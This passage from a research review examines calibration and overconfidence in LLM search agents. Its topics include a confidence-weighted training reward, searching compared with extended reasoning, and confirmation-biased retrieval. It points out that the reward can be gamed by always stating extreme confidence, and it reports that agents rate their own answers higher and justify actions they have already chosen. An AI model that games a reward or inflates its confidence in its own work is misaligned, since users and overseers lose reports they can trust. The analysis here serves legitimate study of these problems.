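Some of the overconfidence appears only after the search ends. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked small Qwen agents for their confidence after the last search and again after they had written an answer. The agents had the same documents both times, but their calibration error was higher after answering. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models give higher ratings to answers labelled as their own, which may be related. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise suggests that agents justify an action they have already chosen instead of criticising it.

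Xu and colleagues then trained an agent to do better with the same search system, using a reward of *c* for a right answer and −*c* for a wrong one, where *c* is the agent's stated confidence, limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. Compared with training that rewarded only right answers, this cut average calibration error from 52 points to 18, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 37%. The reward isn't a proper scoring rule. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns (2*p* − 1)*c* on average, so the best policy is to claim 90% whenever *p* is above one half and 10% whenever it is below. If *p* were spread evenly from 0 to 1, that policy would leave a calibration error of 15 points. Training with this reward still reduced calibration error far more than better search did for any model in Chen and colleagues' test, though the agents and questions were different.

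### New evidence and more of the same text

A search result adds no evidence for a claim if the search would have returned it whether or not the claim was true. More reasoning also adds no evidence about a fact the model never learned, such as someone's birthday. In mathematics, however, the answer follows from the question, so running a program can expose a mistake without providing new information about the world.

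Zhao and colleagues tested this distinction by giving GPT-5 mini the same BrowseComp-Plus questions with and without a search tool. With search, more computation raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0% of all questions. Without search, it used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens but got no more questions right, and the share it answered wrongly rose by more than 10 percentage points. These results are the best support for the claim that gathering more evidence can reduce overconfident mistakes and that longer reasoning alone can increase them.

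A search doesn't always add independent evidence, though. An agent that suspects the answer is Lyon may search for pages about Lyon, and will find plenty whether or not that answer is right. Xuan and colleagues note that retrieved passages often share words with the query, and that agents mistake this overlap for support.

More searching also doesn't make up for evidence that an agent can't find or use. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) translated documents from BrowseComp-Plus into other languages. Accuracy fell by roughly 16 to 23 points with the better search program, and calibration error rose, even though the agents generally ran more searches than they had with the original documents.
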